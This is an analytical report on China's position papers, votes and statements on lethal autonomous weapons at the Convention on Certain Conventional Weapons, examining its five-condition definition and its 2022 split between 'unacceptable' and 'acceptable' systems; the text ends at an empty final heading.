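# China's official positions on military AI, autonomous weapons and human control

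## The documents, the forum and the basic terms

China has set out official views on military artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016, mostly in papers that its diplomats submitted to United Nations meetings in Geneva. Military AI covers any use of the technology by armed forces, from sorting intelligence reports to steering drones. Governments have argued longest about autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets by themselves after a person has switched them on. China favours banning some of these weapons and regulating others, while its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), develop military AI. None of the Chinese texts is a treaty. How far each one commits China depends on its form, who issued it, and the meaning of words such as "autonomous" and "control", which governments use in different senses.

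### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons too cruel or indiscriminate for use in war. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate to military gain, and take precautions before attacking.

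According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the convention contains only general provisions, including the procedure for adding to it. The prohibitions are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and may stay out of the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, a rule the parties recalled in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). China could therefore take part in adopting any future CCW protocol on autonomous weapons without joining it.

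The CCW had 128 states parties by November 2026, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They normally meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. The last three review conferences were in December 2016, December 2021 and November 2026.

Expert groups do the detailed work between meetings of the parties. After informal talks in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on what the CCW calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. The "experts" are national delegations. Any party may attend, and campaign groups, universities and the Red Cross also take part. The GGE cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who decide whether it continues, for how long and with what mandate. It is best known for eleven guiding principles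 from 2018 and 2019, the first of which affirms that IHL applies fully to these weapons.

All these bodies decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no party objects, although the treaty does not explicitly require this. Elvira Rosert traces the history in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and the treaty requires later protocols to be adopted in the same way. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that this failure to agree had not created a rule and that the parties could choose another procedure, but the parties kept the old one. A statement in the UN papers for the 2001 Second Review Conference affirmed that they had never taken a decision by vote.

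In practice the custom gives every state a veto. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the annual meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate on autonomous weapons, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had faced the same obstacle years earlier and concluded their treaties elsewhere.

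The veto makes China's conduct harder to interpret. Because a single objection can block a proposal, a government that dislikes it can stay silent while another government objects. China's silence is therefore weak evidence of support, and its joining a consensus shows only that it could accept the text.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States in the CCW disagree about which weapons the term LAWS covers and whether they need to settle the question. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that some delegations called a working definition essential, while others thought the lack of one should not hold up the talks. China's position paper from that year, included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, lists five characteristics of LAWS, which make its description much narrower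 than the usual one.

The U.S. Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and assists victims of war, give that usual description in almost the same words. The department's standing policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The ICRC uses the same two verbs, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that "engage" means to apply force.

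According to the ICRC, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon applies force when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC (2026) repeated this point in a later position paper.

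A weapon can fit this description without using AI. Mines do, as do certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, and, in at least some modes, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. A drone that only navigates by itself does not fit, nor does software that recommends targets to an officer. The ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. Under either definition, autonomous weapons are already in service, so a ban on everything that meets the description would cover existing weapons as well as future ones.

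### Approving, supervising and setting limits

"Human control" can mean that people direct a weapon, supervise it or are able to stop it. For example, a ship's crew could use the same anti-missile gun in three ways. An officer might approve each shot after the gun detects an incoming object. The gun might fire on its own while the officer watches and can interrupt it. Or the crew might set limits beforehand (this sector, the next two hours, only objects above a certain speed) and leave the gun to operate within them.

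Academics call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, these terms roughly match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. However, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon does not have to approve each target individually and may instead select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, is too broad. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one.

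A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous under the American definition because it can attack without anyone's input. Its design must let the operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Limits set in advance, by contrast, don't require anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to break it off or obtain new input from the operator. The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also regard such limits as a form of control. Their 2020 joint report, which Grounded Curiosity summarises in *Operationalising human control*, lists restrictions on the type of target among the measures that together keep people in control of force.

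A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack. The ICRC reports that people now supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and that armed forces generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. A promise of human control would therefore change little if it meant only this kind of supervision, but requiring a person to approve every target would be a major change.

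The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not specify how much judgment is required. American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. The directive containing the standard dates from January 2023, and in 2026 the White House ordered a review of it within 90 days.

In general debates about AI, "loss of control" means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. The ICRC uses "loss of human control" over decisions on life and death to mean that people have handed the choice of target to a weapon, even if the weapon is working exactly as its designers intended.

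### Who speaks for China, and with what weight

The Foreign Ministry makes most of China's public statements on these issues. China's ambassador for disarmament affairs leads the delegation in Geneva, and the ministry's spokespeople answer reporters' questions in Beijing. The Ministry of National Defence also has spokespeople, but it does not command the troops. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A diplomat in Geneva therefore speaks for the state, but the diplomat's assurances are not orders to the armed forces. Xi's words carry more authority with both because he leads the party, the state and the commission. Outsiders usually learn what he has told a foreign president from an official summary.

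A position paper states what a government thinks or wants other governments to do. It is not binding, even if it has a UN document number. UNODA lists China's 2021 paper as a working paper of the Sixth Review Conference, which shows that China submitted it, but not whether any other government agreed with it. AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, misleadingly marks two Chinese position papers as "enacted", though neither made any law: *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) and *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). These papers are still the best source for China's reasoning, because officials had time to word them carefully.

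A vote in the UN General Assembly shows a state's choice more clearly than its reasoning. Resolutions on weapons are recommendations, and a state may vote for one even if it dislikes some of the wording. But it must vote for or against the text, or openly abstain, when it can no longer change the wording. Delegations often add an explanation of vote, and the tally is easy to misread without it.

A joint statement contains wording that both governments have approved. It is normally a political commitment that no court can enforce, but either side can quote it back to the other. A readout is weaker because it is one government's account of a meeting. It can leave out whatever the other side thought most important, and if an agreement appears in only one readout, that government's word is the only evidence for it. When both governments publish the same sentence, that sentence is close to a joint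 statement in substance, even if it is unsigned.

Spokespeople's remarks are also official, but many are short replies to questions about the day's news. They are good evidence that China's position has not changed, but poor evidence of a change in policy until a fuller text follows.

The UN register has the 2021 working paper only in English, whereas the conference's own reports exist in all six UN languages. Readers who want the paper's Chinese wording have to use the Foreign Ministry's version.

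China's main texts are listed below with the votes, and with one conference report that China accepted but did not write alone.

| Date | Text or event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2016 | Paper for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference | Position paper |
| April 2018 | Paper on LAWS for the GGE | Position paper |
| 13 December 2021 | Paper on military applications of AI, for the Sixth Review Conference | Position paper |
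| 2022 | Paper on LAWS for the GGE | Working paper |
| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution 78/241 on LAWS | UN vote |
| 16 November 2024 | Xi's meeting with President Biden in Lima | Readouts from each government |
| December 2024 | General Assembly resolution 79/62 on LAWS | UN vote |
| November 2026 | Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen | Chinese readout |
| 21 November 2026 | Final report of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference | Conference text, by consensus |

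## The 2018 definition and its five conditions

China's December 2016 paper for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference did not define LAWS. China argued that states had to agree on a definition before they could properly discuss anything else. It said they would need to decide how to grade levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what role people play. China wanted strict wording on the human role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control", which other delegations used, as too vague.

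Although China had not yet defined these weapons, it doubted that they could distinguish soldiers from civilians, said that they could not make decisions about proportionality, and expected it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. China thought IHL should govern them "in principle", but that existing safeguards were too weak. Many states review new weapons for legality before fielding them. China considered these reviews helpful but insufficient, because each state conducts them differently and the results are not binding.

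It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not other military lasers, so the comparison already suggested a ban on a narrow class of weapon. China also wrote that LAWS adapt well to their surroundings and would suit missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat.

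### The April 2018 paper

When the GGE met in April 2018, delegations were still arguing over how to describe the weapons under discussion. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) had proposed that they identify characteristics and not negotiate a definition. China also offered characteristics, but it wanted a definition built from them. It named five that it thought any definition should include, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that covers the meetings. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reproduce the list:

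1. Lethality: a "sufficient pay load (charge)" and the means to kill.
2. Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of carrying out a task.
3. Impossibility of termination: "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
4. Indiscriminate effect: the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: the device can learn by interacting with its environment and expand its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

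UNODA lists the paper only in English, which matters because some of the conditions turn on a single English word.

China asked for less on the law than it had in 2016. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that the new paper left out the call for a protocol and only urged "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". China repeated its concern about telling soldiers from civilians and again asked states to be cautious. It described human-machine interaction as a way to prevent indiscriminate killing by weapons that had broken away from human control. It also warned against "pre-set premises" that might hold back AI technology.

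On 13 April, a few days after the paper appeared, the Chinese delegation told the meeting that it wanted to negotiate a protocol after all, but only to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China returned to the comparison with blinding lasers in a 2022 paper.

### What each condition requires

Lethality is the easiest condition to meet. It depends on what the weapon carries, not whom it is meant to hit, so a gun that shoots down missiles meets it if the shells could also kill a person. An unarmed reconnaissance drone does not meet it, however independently it flies. China gives this example in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concern. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), some delegations called lethality essential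 to the description, while others wanted to examine the word in light of the broader idea of using force.

China's definition of autonomy excludes most armed drones. A UK parliamentary committee chair observed that the American-made Reaper, as armed forces deploy it, is not autonomous. The definition also excludes a defence system against rockets and mortar shells that delegates studied in 2018. The system is highly automated because incoming fire leaves little time, but operators oversee it and can intervene. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous, whereas the Chinese definition excludes them because they are supervised. Kania also concludes that even limited human involvement would take a weapon outside the definition.

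It is less clear when the "entire process" begins. If it included the order to launch, no weapon could qualify, because a person has to give that order. In its 2022 paper, China described the purpose of autonomy as helping weapons accomplish "missions assigned by human beings", which implies that a weapon can receive its mission from a person and still be autonomous. On this more workable reading, the process would begin after launch or activation.

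Taddeo and Blanchard object to any definition that treats autonomy as a lack of control. A machine can operate without help while a person supervises it and can intervene. On their view, the important decision is how much control people should keep, and states can make that decision whatever the machine can do alone.

The third condition resembles a 2017 definition from the Netherlands, which also described an autonomous weapon as one whose attack people cannot stop after launch. Many simple weapons share this property, including ordinary artillery shells. But a weapon with an off switch does not meet the condition, and Kania points out that even a failsafe meant only for malfunctions would exclude it. China's text leaves unclear whether the condition covers a munition that destroys itself after two hours but that nobody can stop sooner. Delegates in 2018 discussed whether weapons with a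 manual override, or with a self-destruct or self-deactivation function, should come under the GGE's mandate.

In 2018 the condition was that nobody could terminate "the device", and in 2022 China changed "the device" to "the operation". The later version is clearer, because soldiers can usually destroy a device by shooting at it, but the people in its path care about whether someone can call off the attack.

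The condition of indiscriminate effect requires much more than poor aim or poor judgment. A weapon meets it only if it kills regardless of its target, and almost no weapon with a target profile does. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts heard about one weapon under development that has such a profile, an underwater vessel that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship. If the register were out of date and the vessel sank a ferry, the attack might violate IHL, but the vessel would not meet the condition because it would still have been choosing between targets.

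The fourth condition, indiscriminate killing, is the biggest change from the 2016 paper, which presented such killing as something LAWS were likely to do because machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. By 2018 China had made it part of the definition of LAWS. The fourth condition therefore excludes the weapon that worried China in 2016, one that tries to distinguish soldiers from civilians but does it badly.

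The evolution condition has two parts. The weapon must learn from its surroundings, and the learning must expand its abilities beyond what people expected. Weapons that follow fixed rules don't meet this condition, including autonomous weapons that contain no AI. On the most natural reading, a drone also fails the condition if engineers trained its software on photographs to recognise tanks and froze the software before launch, because the learning took place in a laboratory, under supervision.

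Of the twelve definitions from states and international organisations that Taddeo and Blanchard compared, only China's and France's stressed learning. Taddeo and Blanchard approve of this emphasis because learning is what makes AI weapons hard to predict. The second part of the condition is harder to apply because the text does not specify whose expectations count, the engineer's or the commander's. A manufacturer could also keep a weapon from meeting the condition by warning buyers to expect surprises. China seems to have recognised the difficulty, since in 2022 it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for two of the five conditions, autonomy and evolution.

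### Whether a weapon must meet all five

The 2018 paper says that LAWS "should include but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The natural reading is that every LAWS has at least these five and may have others, though the paper does not state outright that a weapon with only four falls outside the definition.

The alternatives to requiring all five characteristics are harder to defend. If any one were enough, lethality alone would make a hand grenade a LAWS. The list could also describe typical features, most of which a weapon should have, but China did not indicate how many would suffice. The phrase "not be limited to" does not loosen the test either, because adding items to a list of requirements makes the test harder to pass.

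Later wording supports the strict reading, under which a system must meet all five conditions. In 2022 China applied nearly the same list to the weapons it would prohibit and referred to systems "with all of the five characteristics". A glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, states that these systems "should meet, but not be limited to" the five. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), also treats the criteria as cumulative and finds that China kept them unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions. The 2018 paper alone strongly implies that all five must hold together but does not state it.

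Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and only the combination that meets all five is a LAWS. Five others miss by a single condition. A definition that required only lethality and autonomy would cover eight combinations, because the other three conditions could go either way. Each further requirement halves that number, so adding all three leaves one. A sixth requirement, which the definition's opening words permit, would leave one combination out of 64.

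These are counts of logically possible combinations, some of which nobody would build and some of which describe thousands of weapons already in service. The conditions also overlap. If the power to stop a weapon is a form of human control, then a weapon that people can stop can't be autonomous in China's sense. That rules out the eight combinations in which a weapon is both autonomous and stoppable, leaving 24, one of which is still a LAWS.

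### Real and hypothetical weapons against the test

The table below applies the 2018 wording literally and assumes that anyone able to stop a weapon has some control over it. The first four rows describe existing kinds of weapon, and the rest describe hypothetical ones.

| Weapon | Lethal | Autonomous | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
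| Ship's close-in defence gun, with a crew able to switch it off | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition with no link to its operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Buried anti-personnel mine with no timer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Drone swarm with fixed software and a set target profile, no recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| The same swarm, set to attack anything that moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
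| Weapon that learns in the field, with a target profile and a stop command | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| The same learning weapon without the stop command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Learning weapon that attacks anyone and cannot be stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The close-in gun is the clearest case of a weapon that many people would call autonomous and China would not. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts described such guns as engaging incoming targets autonomously "based on clearly defined parameters". Those parameters make the gun selective, its rules do not change in use, and the crew can turn it off. Even if the crew set the limits and then left the gun to fire unwatched, it would still not meet the last three conditions.

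The loitering munition in the table searches for radar signals and is assumed to be out of contact after launch. Both the Pentagon and the ICRC would call it an autonomous weapon. It doesn't meet China's definition because it looks for radars and doesn't learn. With an abort command, it would meet only one of the five conditions instead of three, even though it would still choose targets the same way.

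The mine fits the definition better than any other existing weapon in the table. It waits without human control, nobody can stop it remotely, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. However, a Chinese diplomat could reasonably object to the "yes" under autonomy. Taddeo and Blanchard class landmines as automatic because they pursue no goal and only react to a trigger, and China asked the GGE in 2022 to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones. But the second condition doesn't make that distinction, since it requires only that people neither intervene nor exercise control.

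The two swarms show how much the fifth condition matters. One attacks only vehicles that match a profile, while the other attacks whatever moves, in a village or on a battlefield, and nobody can recall it. The second swarm is not a LAWS under the 2018 definition because its software stays the same after launch, even though most people would want a treaty on autonomous weapons to cover it before almost anything else. Drones in a swarm may well behave in ways that surprise their designers, but they don't meet the condition unless they learn.

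The ability to learn in the field does not determine whether a weapon meets the definition either. The learning weapon with a stop command meets two conditions. Without the command it meets four, and only its target profile keeps it outside the definition, but learning might change that profile. Delegates in 2018 worried that a machine able to learn and evolve might redefine its own targets. If so, a weapon could fall outside the definition when it leaves the factory and come to meet it during a battle. The 2018 list contains nothing about when to apply the test.

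### Whether a ban on such weapons would cost anything

Critics conclude that the definition covers almost no weapon a military would want. They argue that no sensible commander would order a weapon that cannot be stopped, kills without regard to target and develops abilities its makers did not expect, because it would endanger the army that launched it as much as the enemy. The ban would also add little to existing law, since international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Kania wrote in 2018 that prohibiting weapons with these characteristics could be a symbolic step that implicitly legitimized other highly autonomous weapons. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako calls China's stance comfortable and low-risk.

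Other governments have faced the same complaint. Britain described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine could do at the time, and said it had no plans to acquire such weapons. The campaign group Article 36 replied that this might sound progressive "without actually applying any constraint". France stated in 2016 that LAWS did not yet exist and described them as having no link at all to the chain of command. Taddeo and Blanchard, who collected these examples, argue that definitions built around futuristic machines draw attention away from existing weapons and leave them unregulated.

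The claim that no army would want such a weapon is partly wrong. Armies have laid great numbers of mines, which cannot be called off and cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that nobody can stop also has a military advantage, because it has no radio link for an enemy to jam or hijack. The claim is much stronger for a weapon that meets all five conditions than for one that meets only one. An army might accept a weapon it couldn't recall, or even one that killed indiscriminately, but it would have little reason to want both in a machine whose behaviour it could not predict.

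One defence of the definition is that governments can agree more easily on a narrow category than on a broad one. China made roughly this argument in 2022, when it warned that a wider discussion would produce more disagreement and make any outcome less likely. The protocol on blinding lasers gives the argument some support, because it made a narrow prohibition law.

The record of the April 2018 meeting supports it less well. The campaigner Mary Wareham writes in *Report on Activities* (2018) that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected negotiations on new law. They rejected a treaty of any scope, when China had already presented its narrow list. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) also heard a suggestion to postpone several disputed matters, including lethality, the "stop button" and the extent to which self-learning should be a characteristic.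 These correspond to three of China's five conditions, so accepting China's core would have meant first settling the matters that the suggestion would have postponed. China was still waiting for a shared definition in 2023, when Reaching Critical Will reported that it told the GGE it would support a legal instrument once states had reached a common understanding on that and other issues and "conditions are ripe".

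A second defence is that China meant the list as a starting point. The texts show some openness to revision. The 2018 list is "not limited to" its five items, and in 2022 China wrote that sorting weapons into classes would not hamper further discussion of the definition. China's request for better criteria on autonomy and evolution could matter in practice. For example, a clear rule that brief or nominal supervision does not count as control would bring more weapons within the second condition.

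But neither passage offers to drop a condition or to include weapons that meet only four of the five. China invited others to add characteristics, which would narrow the definition, and to clarify two existing ones, which could narrow or broaden it. If China had regarded the list as a first draft, it might also have changed it more after several years of criticism. Its edits between 2018 and 2022 were small, such as replacing "device" with "operation" and "indiscriminate effect" with "indiscriminate killing".

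The best-supported defence is that the fourth and fifth conditions describe real dangers. On the fourth, the 2016 paper states China's fear that LAWS would fail to recognise civilians and kill them, and its doubt that national reviews would prevent this. The fifth condition points to a specific weakness in those reviews. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which pointed out that a system that goes on learning after deployment is no longer the system that its reviewers approved. They also quote the ICRC's explanation that a legal review depends on foreseeing a weapon's effects, usually through testing. Test results are of little use if learning has since changed how the weapon behaves. The GGE's 2018 report recorded that self-learning and "self-evolution" needed further study.

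These dangers don't depend on each other, however. An indiscriminate weapon threatens civilians whether or not it learns, and a learning weapon can change beyond what its legal review covered even if it began with a careful list of targets. A definition that required lethality and at least one of the two features, indiscriminate effect or learning, would have covered twelve of the 32 combinations, including the swarm that attacks anything that moves and both of the learning weapons with target profiles. China's definition excludes all three weapons because it requires both features, along with complete autonomy and the impossibility of termination.

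## Which weapons China would prohibit

On 13 April 2018, China announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners then asked its delegates what the ban would cover, and China confirmed that it was "limited to use only", according to a statement issued that day by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups. Wareham, the coalition's coordinator, recorded that China would ban using these weapons but not developing or producing them. The coalition added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries calling for a ban, which reached 26 that week.

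The limit therefore comes from the campaigners' account of an exchange with the delegation, but it fits the 2016 paper, which also proposed a protocol on use.

### What a ban on use leaves free

A treaty that bans only the use of a weapon in conflict still allows governments to develop, test, manufacture and stockpile it. They may also sell it, unless the treaty separately forbids transfers.

Governments first banned only the use of chemical weapons, and later banned their possession too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, but many states joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union later built stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes. Iraq was a party to the protocol when it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, to which China is a party, bans development,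 production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. It also requires states to destroy the weapons they have and provides for inspections to check that they comply.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China has repeatedly named as its model, is closer to the 1925 approach. It forbids states to use these lasers or transfer them to anyone, but does not forbid them to develop, make or keep them. This focus on use is normal for the CCW. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) describes the CCW's protocols as banning or restricting the use of particular weapons. A protocol that copied the laser ban would still cover slightly more than China offered in 2018, because it would also ban transfers.

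There is a reasonable case for banning only the use of these weapons. A ban on development would be hard to verify, because software that helps a drone recognise objects and fly in formation also has civilian uses, and an inspector can't tell from the outside what a drone's code will make it do. Such a ban might also obstruct harmless research. On that second concern, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots passed on a suggestion from engineers and roboticists that a definition should focus on selecting and attacking targets, which would exclude civilian uses of autonomy. That doesn't solve the verification problem, but a ban on use would also be hard to verify. After an attack, investigators would have to establish that nobody could have intervened, and most of the evidence would be in the attacker's own records.

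A ban on use is also poorly suited to the weapons China would prohibit. Two of their five characteristics, that they cannot be stopped and that they can learn in the field, are largely design decisions that engineers make years before a war. If the law applies only to use, a commander has to judge the weapon before launching it, because by definition nobody can stop it afterwards. The commander would also have to foresee that it would develop beyond human expectations, which is close to a contradiction. A ban on development would put these questions to people who can still change the design.

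Kania points out that on the day of the announcement the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. She concludes that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. The two announcements were compatible, however, because the commitment applied only to the use of these weapons in war.

### The two classes in the 2022 working paper

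China set out a fuller scheme in a paper at the GGE's July 2022 session (China, 2022). It first circulated the English text marked "Unofficial Translation", and the UN issued the same text in August.

China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into two categories, prohibiting the "unacceptable" and regulating the "acceptable". China lists the steps between noticing a target and attacking it, which militaries call the kill chain, as observation, orientation, decision and action. It argues that a weapon with autonomy at some of these steps will not necessarily kill indiscriminately. A drone might find a tank by itself, for instance, and then wait for an officer's order to fire. In China's view, general prohibitions or restrictions would therefore cover too many weapons, and could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully.

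China classes weapons as unacceptable if they have all five of the characteristics it listed in 2018, and wrote that such systems "clearly have anti-human characteristics". It suggested that states "could consider" prohibiting them through a legal instrument modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. This wording is weaker than in 2018, when China wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol.

It is less clear whether the proposed ban had become broader. In 2022 China wrote of prohibiting the weapons themselves and did not repeat the words "use only", which could mean that it also wanted to ban building them. But the laser ban it named as a model lets states build and keep the prohibited lasers, so it is safer to infer that China's position had not changed.

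China says acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". By this it means that people can use them in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precaution.

China proposed very few common international rules for the weapons it would regulate. Countries would choose their own measures and how to carry them out "based on their own national situation". They would match the strictness of their rules to the type of weapon, which China calls "tiered and categorized regulation". They would train the people who develop and use these weapons, keep people interacting with the weapons throughout their life cycle, and show more "self-restraint" in research and development. Countries would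 exchange information through case studies and workshops. China also suggested writing ethical norms as a priority. The scheme does not limit the kinds of target an acceptable weapon may attack, the area it may cover or how long it may operate, and no outside body would check compliance.

### Weapons that fit neither class

China sorts weapons into two categories, each with its own list of requirements, so a weapon can fall outside both.

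Suppose a drone patrols a strip of border for a week and attacks vehicles that match a target profile. Nobody watches it, but a duty officer can switch it off by radio at any moment. The drone falls outside the "unacceptable" category because people can terminate its operation. Whether it is acceptable depends on how one reads two consecutive sentences in the working paper. The first requires acceptable weapons to be "always under human control", and the second begins "It means" and gives the three conditions.

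If the conditions define human control, a dependable off switch is enough to meet that requirement. The drone would be acceptable as long as it was also reliable and lawful, even if the duty officer never supervised it. But if "always under human control" has a separate meaning, someone must direct or supervise the weapon. Nobody does this for the drone, so it belongs in neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable class.

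The English grammar supports reading the conditions as a definition, but this is weak evidence because China itself originally labelled the text an unofficial translation. That reading also has a practical problem. The power to suspend an attack is of little use to someone who doesn't know it has begun, so "at any time" arguably implies that someone is paying attention.

Other weapons fit neither class under any reading of those sentences. If an enemy can jam the drone's radio link for an hour, there are times when people cannot suspend it, so it is not acceptable. But people can still terminate the operation once the jamming ends, so it is hard to call termination impossible. The table below applies the 2022 wording to this drone and to several weapons from the previous section.

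| Weapon | Unacceptable? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence gun with a crew watching and able to switch it off | No | Yes, if reliable and lawful |
| Unwatched border drone with an off switch that always works | No | Depends on the meaning of "always under human control" |
| The same drone with a radio link that an enemy can jam | No | No, people cannot always suspend it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition with no link to its operator | No, it selects targets and does not learn | No, nobody can suspend it |
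| Swarm with fixed software that attacks anything that moves, no recall | No, it does not learn | No, nobody can suspend it and it ignores distinction |
| Weapon with all five characteristics | Yes | No |

The swarm is the most troubling case. It would plainly violate international humanitarian law, so it could not count as "acceptable". But violating the law is not enough to make a weapon "unacceptable" as China defines the term, so the new prohibition would not apply to the swarm. Existing law would still forbid its use against civilians.

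If the gap is accepted, the weapons in between would remain subject to existing law and to whatever rules each country adopted. A more generous interpretation is that every autonomous weapon outside the ban would be regulated and would have to meet the three conditions. The text gives it some support, because China wrote of classifying autonomous weapons into only two categories. Under this reading, every autonomous weapon would need a stop command that worked at all times, so the radar-hunting munition would have to be redesigned or withdrawn. The American directive is less strict on this point, since it accepts limits of time and area that a commander sets in advance.

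Under a third interpretation, China would prohibit every weapon that does not meet the conditions for acceptability. This would be one of the broadest bans proposed, but the working paper proposes a legal instrument only for systems with all five characteristics.

Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, reads the scheme in roughly the generous way. He thinks a weapon that doesn't have all five characteristics may have autonomy as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement, which in practice means supervision more than approval of each target. He adds that responsibility becomes harder to assign in these cases, where a machine does much of the work and the person's role is loosely defined. The generous interpretation fits the wording best, but it might differ little from leaving the gap open, because each country would decide for itself how to carry out the duties.

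China introduced the 2022 list, like the 2018 one, with wording that leaves room for additions ("should include but not limited to"). This wording could close the gap only if states used it to add separate grounds for prohibition, so that a weapon could be unacceptable without having all five characteristics. Adding a sixth requirement would widen the gap, because weapons with only the original five would no longer be unacceptable but still couldn't be acceptable without an off switch. Until states agree on an addition, the phrase doesn't place the border drone in either class.

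### Where others draw the line

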